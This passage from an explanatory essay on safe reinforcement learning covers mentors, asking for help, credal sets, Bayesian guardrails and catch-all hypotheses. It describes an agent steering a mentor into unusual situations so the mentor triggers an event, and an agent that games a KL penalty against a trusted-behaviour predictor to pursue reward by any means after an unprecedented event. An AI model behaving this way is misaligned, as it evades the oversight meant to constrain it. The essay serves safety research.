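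The mentor is another weak point, as one of Cohen and Hutter's examples suggests. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer who sees every choice and is trying to tell whether they come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain.

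The safety theorem applies to this event too, so when β is close to 1, the mentor will usually make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent can therefore set up an event and leave the last step to a mentor who would have been unlikely to cause it alone. Trusting the mentor's ordinary behaviour is not enough if the agent can put the mentor in unusual situations.

### Why cautious agents need help

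Caution cannot reliably prevent irreversible mistakes without help or further assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Any rule that picks the right action in one version picks the wrong one when the outcomes are swapped. A maxmin agent that allows for both versions finds the two actions equally bad, and a Bayesian with a symmetrical prior has no reason to prefer either one.

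An agent can choose correctly if a mentor shows it what to do, but it may have to keep asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary problems, where no mistake is catastrophic.

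The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. Its agent assumes that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen. Under standard learning assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both fall to zero over time. This benchmark is demanding because it includes the reward from better situations that the mentor would have reached by avoiding earlier mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the agent and the mentor from the same position, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects could satisfy it.

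The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If each situation has *n* dimensions, the regret bound grows as the number of steps *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten dimensions, a million steps reduce the bound on the average shortfall per step by only about half, ignoring constants. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that separates dangerous situations from safe ones. If a new hazard looks just like a familiar situation, the agent will have no reason to ask.

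### How wide the set should be

An agent without a mentor relies only on its credal set for protection, and adding hazards to the set does not always make its behaviour safer. In the trap bandit, suppose the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often and that any trap goes off in 1% of pulls. The table shows the lowest average reward from each arm under several credal sets. The last set also allows worlds in which every pull loses 1,000.

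| Worlds the credal set allows | Better arm | Worse arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traps | 0.7 | 0.3 | Better arm |
| No traps, or a trap on the better arm | −9.3 | 0.3 | Worse arm |
| The same, or traps on both arms | −9.3 | −9.7 | Better arm |
| Anything at all | −1,000 | −1,000 | Either |

The agent avoids the better arm only with the set in the second row. Adding a world with traps on both arms makes the agent choose the better arm again, even though it now considers more hazards. A private coin doesn't change this, because the better arm is still worth 0.4 more when both have traps. If the agent could refuse to play, it would refuse under either of the two widest sets. Worst-case caution about everything is useful only if the agent has an option that stays safe in the worst case.

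*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation to measure the effect of the width of the set of plausible theories. An agent chooses among the ten arms of a bandit without knowing how their visible features determine the reward. If it receives a reward above some limit, the bandit explodes and the run ends. This represents cases where the agent's goal conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks an arm if any plausible theory gives it too high a chance of causing an explosion. The guardrail selects the plausible theories by listing all theories from most to least probable and keeping each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total.

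With α close to 1, the guardrail considered few theories and seldom blocked anything, so explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it considered many theories and blocked almost every arm, which left few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a Bayesian guardrail that averaged the chance of an explosion over all the theories. The Bayesian guardrail had no explosions when its limit on that chance was strict enough, but many when the limit was loose. A Bayesian can therefore be very cautious by setting a low limit, without taking the worst case over a set of theories.

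Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set if α is below δ times its prior probability. Their simulation has 1,024 equally probable theories, so a 90% guarantee would need α to be below about 0.0001. Such a small α makes the guardrail very conservative. They leave open how to limit this overcaution, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. The guarantee also does not apply if the true theory has zero prior probability. They would like bounds based on partial explanations, which would not require any one theory to describe the whole world. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are partial in this sense, but a hypothesis still has to be true for its guarantee to apply.

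### Hazards that drop out of the decision

A hazard may be among the agent's hypotheses and still have no effect on what it does. One example was the meteor that would make all of a gambler's actions equally worthless. Another is the hypothesis that anything could happen, whatever the agent does. An agent that gives this hypothesis a probability of 5% and an ordinary game 95% plays as though the ordinary game were certain. Admitting that it may have overlooked something therefore doesn't make the agent more cautious.

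A Knightian union of the two hypotheses, however, can leave the agent with no reason to prefer one move to another. If the "anything" hypothesis allows an outcome worse than any in the ordinary game, every action gets that same worst-case score. A hypothesis in which everything turns out wonderfully has no effect on a union because it never sets the minimum.

The reader who raised the meteor example wanted the agent to be able to ignore such possibilities and avoid the calculation. Ignoring the meteor is harmless if it is equally likely and equally bad whatever the agent does. If the agent's choice of game affects whether the meteor falls, ignoring it is optimistic. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know something about how the hazard depends on its actions.

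### A Bayesian's catch-all hypothesis

A Bayesian can also reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is not on its list. But to learn and choose, it needs to know how likely each observation would be and what each action would be worth under that hypothesis, and "something else" is too vague to determine either. If it fills the gap by treating all actions as equally good, the catch-all has no effect on its choice, just as the meteor had none.

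A more useful catch-all distinguishes familiar actions from new ones. Suppose a familiar action yields 0.3 on average, and a new one yields 0.7 if the Bayesian's list is right. Under the catch-all, familiar actions work as before, but every new action yields −1,000. If the catch-all has a probability of 5%, the new action has an expected value of 0.95 · 0.7 − 0.05 · 1,000 = −49.3, so the Bayesian avoids it. The Bayesian would still avoid it if the catch-all had any probability above about 0.04%.

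An infra-Bayesian agent could give the same 5% to a vaguer hypothesis, under which new actions may have any outcome down to a loss of 1,000, and it would also value the new action at −49.3. The two agents agree across many choices between familiar and new actions because one world, in which every new action is disastrous, is the worst case for all of them. A single prior can therefore reproduce this kind of caution about novelty. The coin bets had no shared worst case, since the worst case for heads was the best case for tails.

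The two agents respond differently when somebody tries a new action and nothing bad happens. This refutes the Bayesian's hypothesis that every new action is disastrous, so the probability of that hypothesis falls to zero. It doesn't refute the infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which is only that a disaster is possible. The Bayesian could instead assume that each new action has the same fixed but unknown chance of disaster, with a uniform prior over that chance. After *n* harmless new actions, it would give the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of disaster. With these payoffs, it would start trying new actions after seeing about 2,500 harmless ones.

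This generalisation is sensible if new actions resemble earlier ones, but not if the next one is dangerous for an unrelated reason. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't generalise between events in this way. The twin for an event that hasn't happened keeps the same fraction of the true model's probability, no matter how many other new events have been harmless. The agent is therefore better protected against an isolated hazard, but slower to benefit from a long record of safe experiments.

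Allowing for novelty can also create a hazard. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for straying from a model that predicts trusted behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail when the predictor is a Bayesian that allows for novel behaviour. For every model of a trusted person, such a predictor also assigns some probability to a model of someone who behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means. If these alternative models hold a thousandth of the total probability, an agent that copies them after the event incurs a total penalty of only about 10 bits (log₂ 1000), however long it continues.

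More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, a language model. The agent exploited the probability that Mixtral still assigned to simple behaviour, and the result was bad but not catastrophic. The researchers propose replacing the predictor with one that requests human help when its predictions are uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version is too hard to compute, and they could not test the approach in practice.
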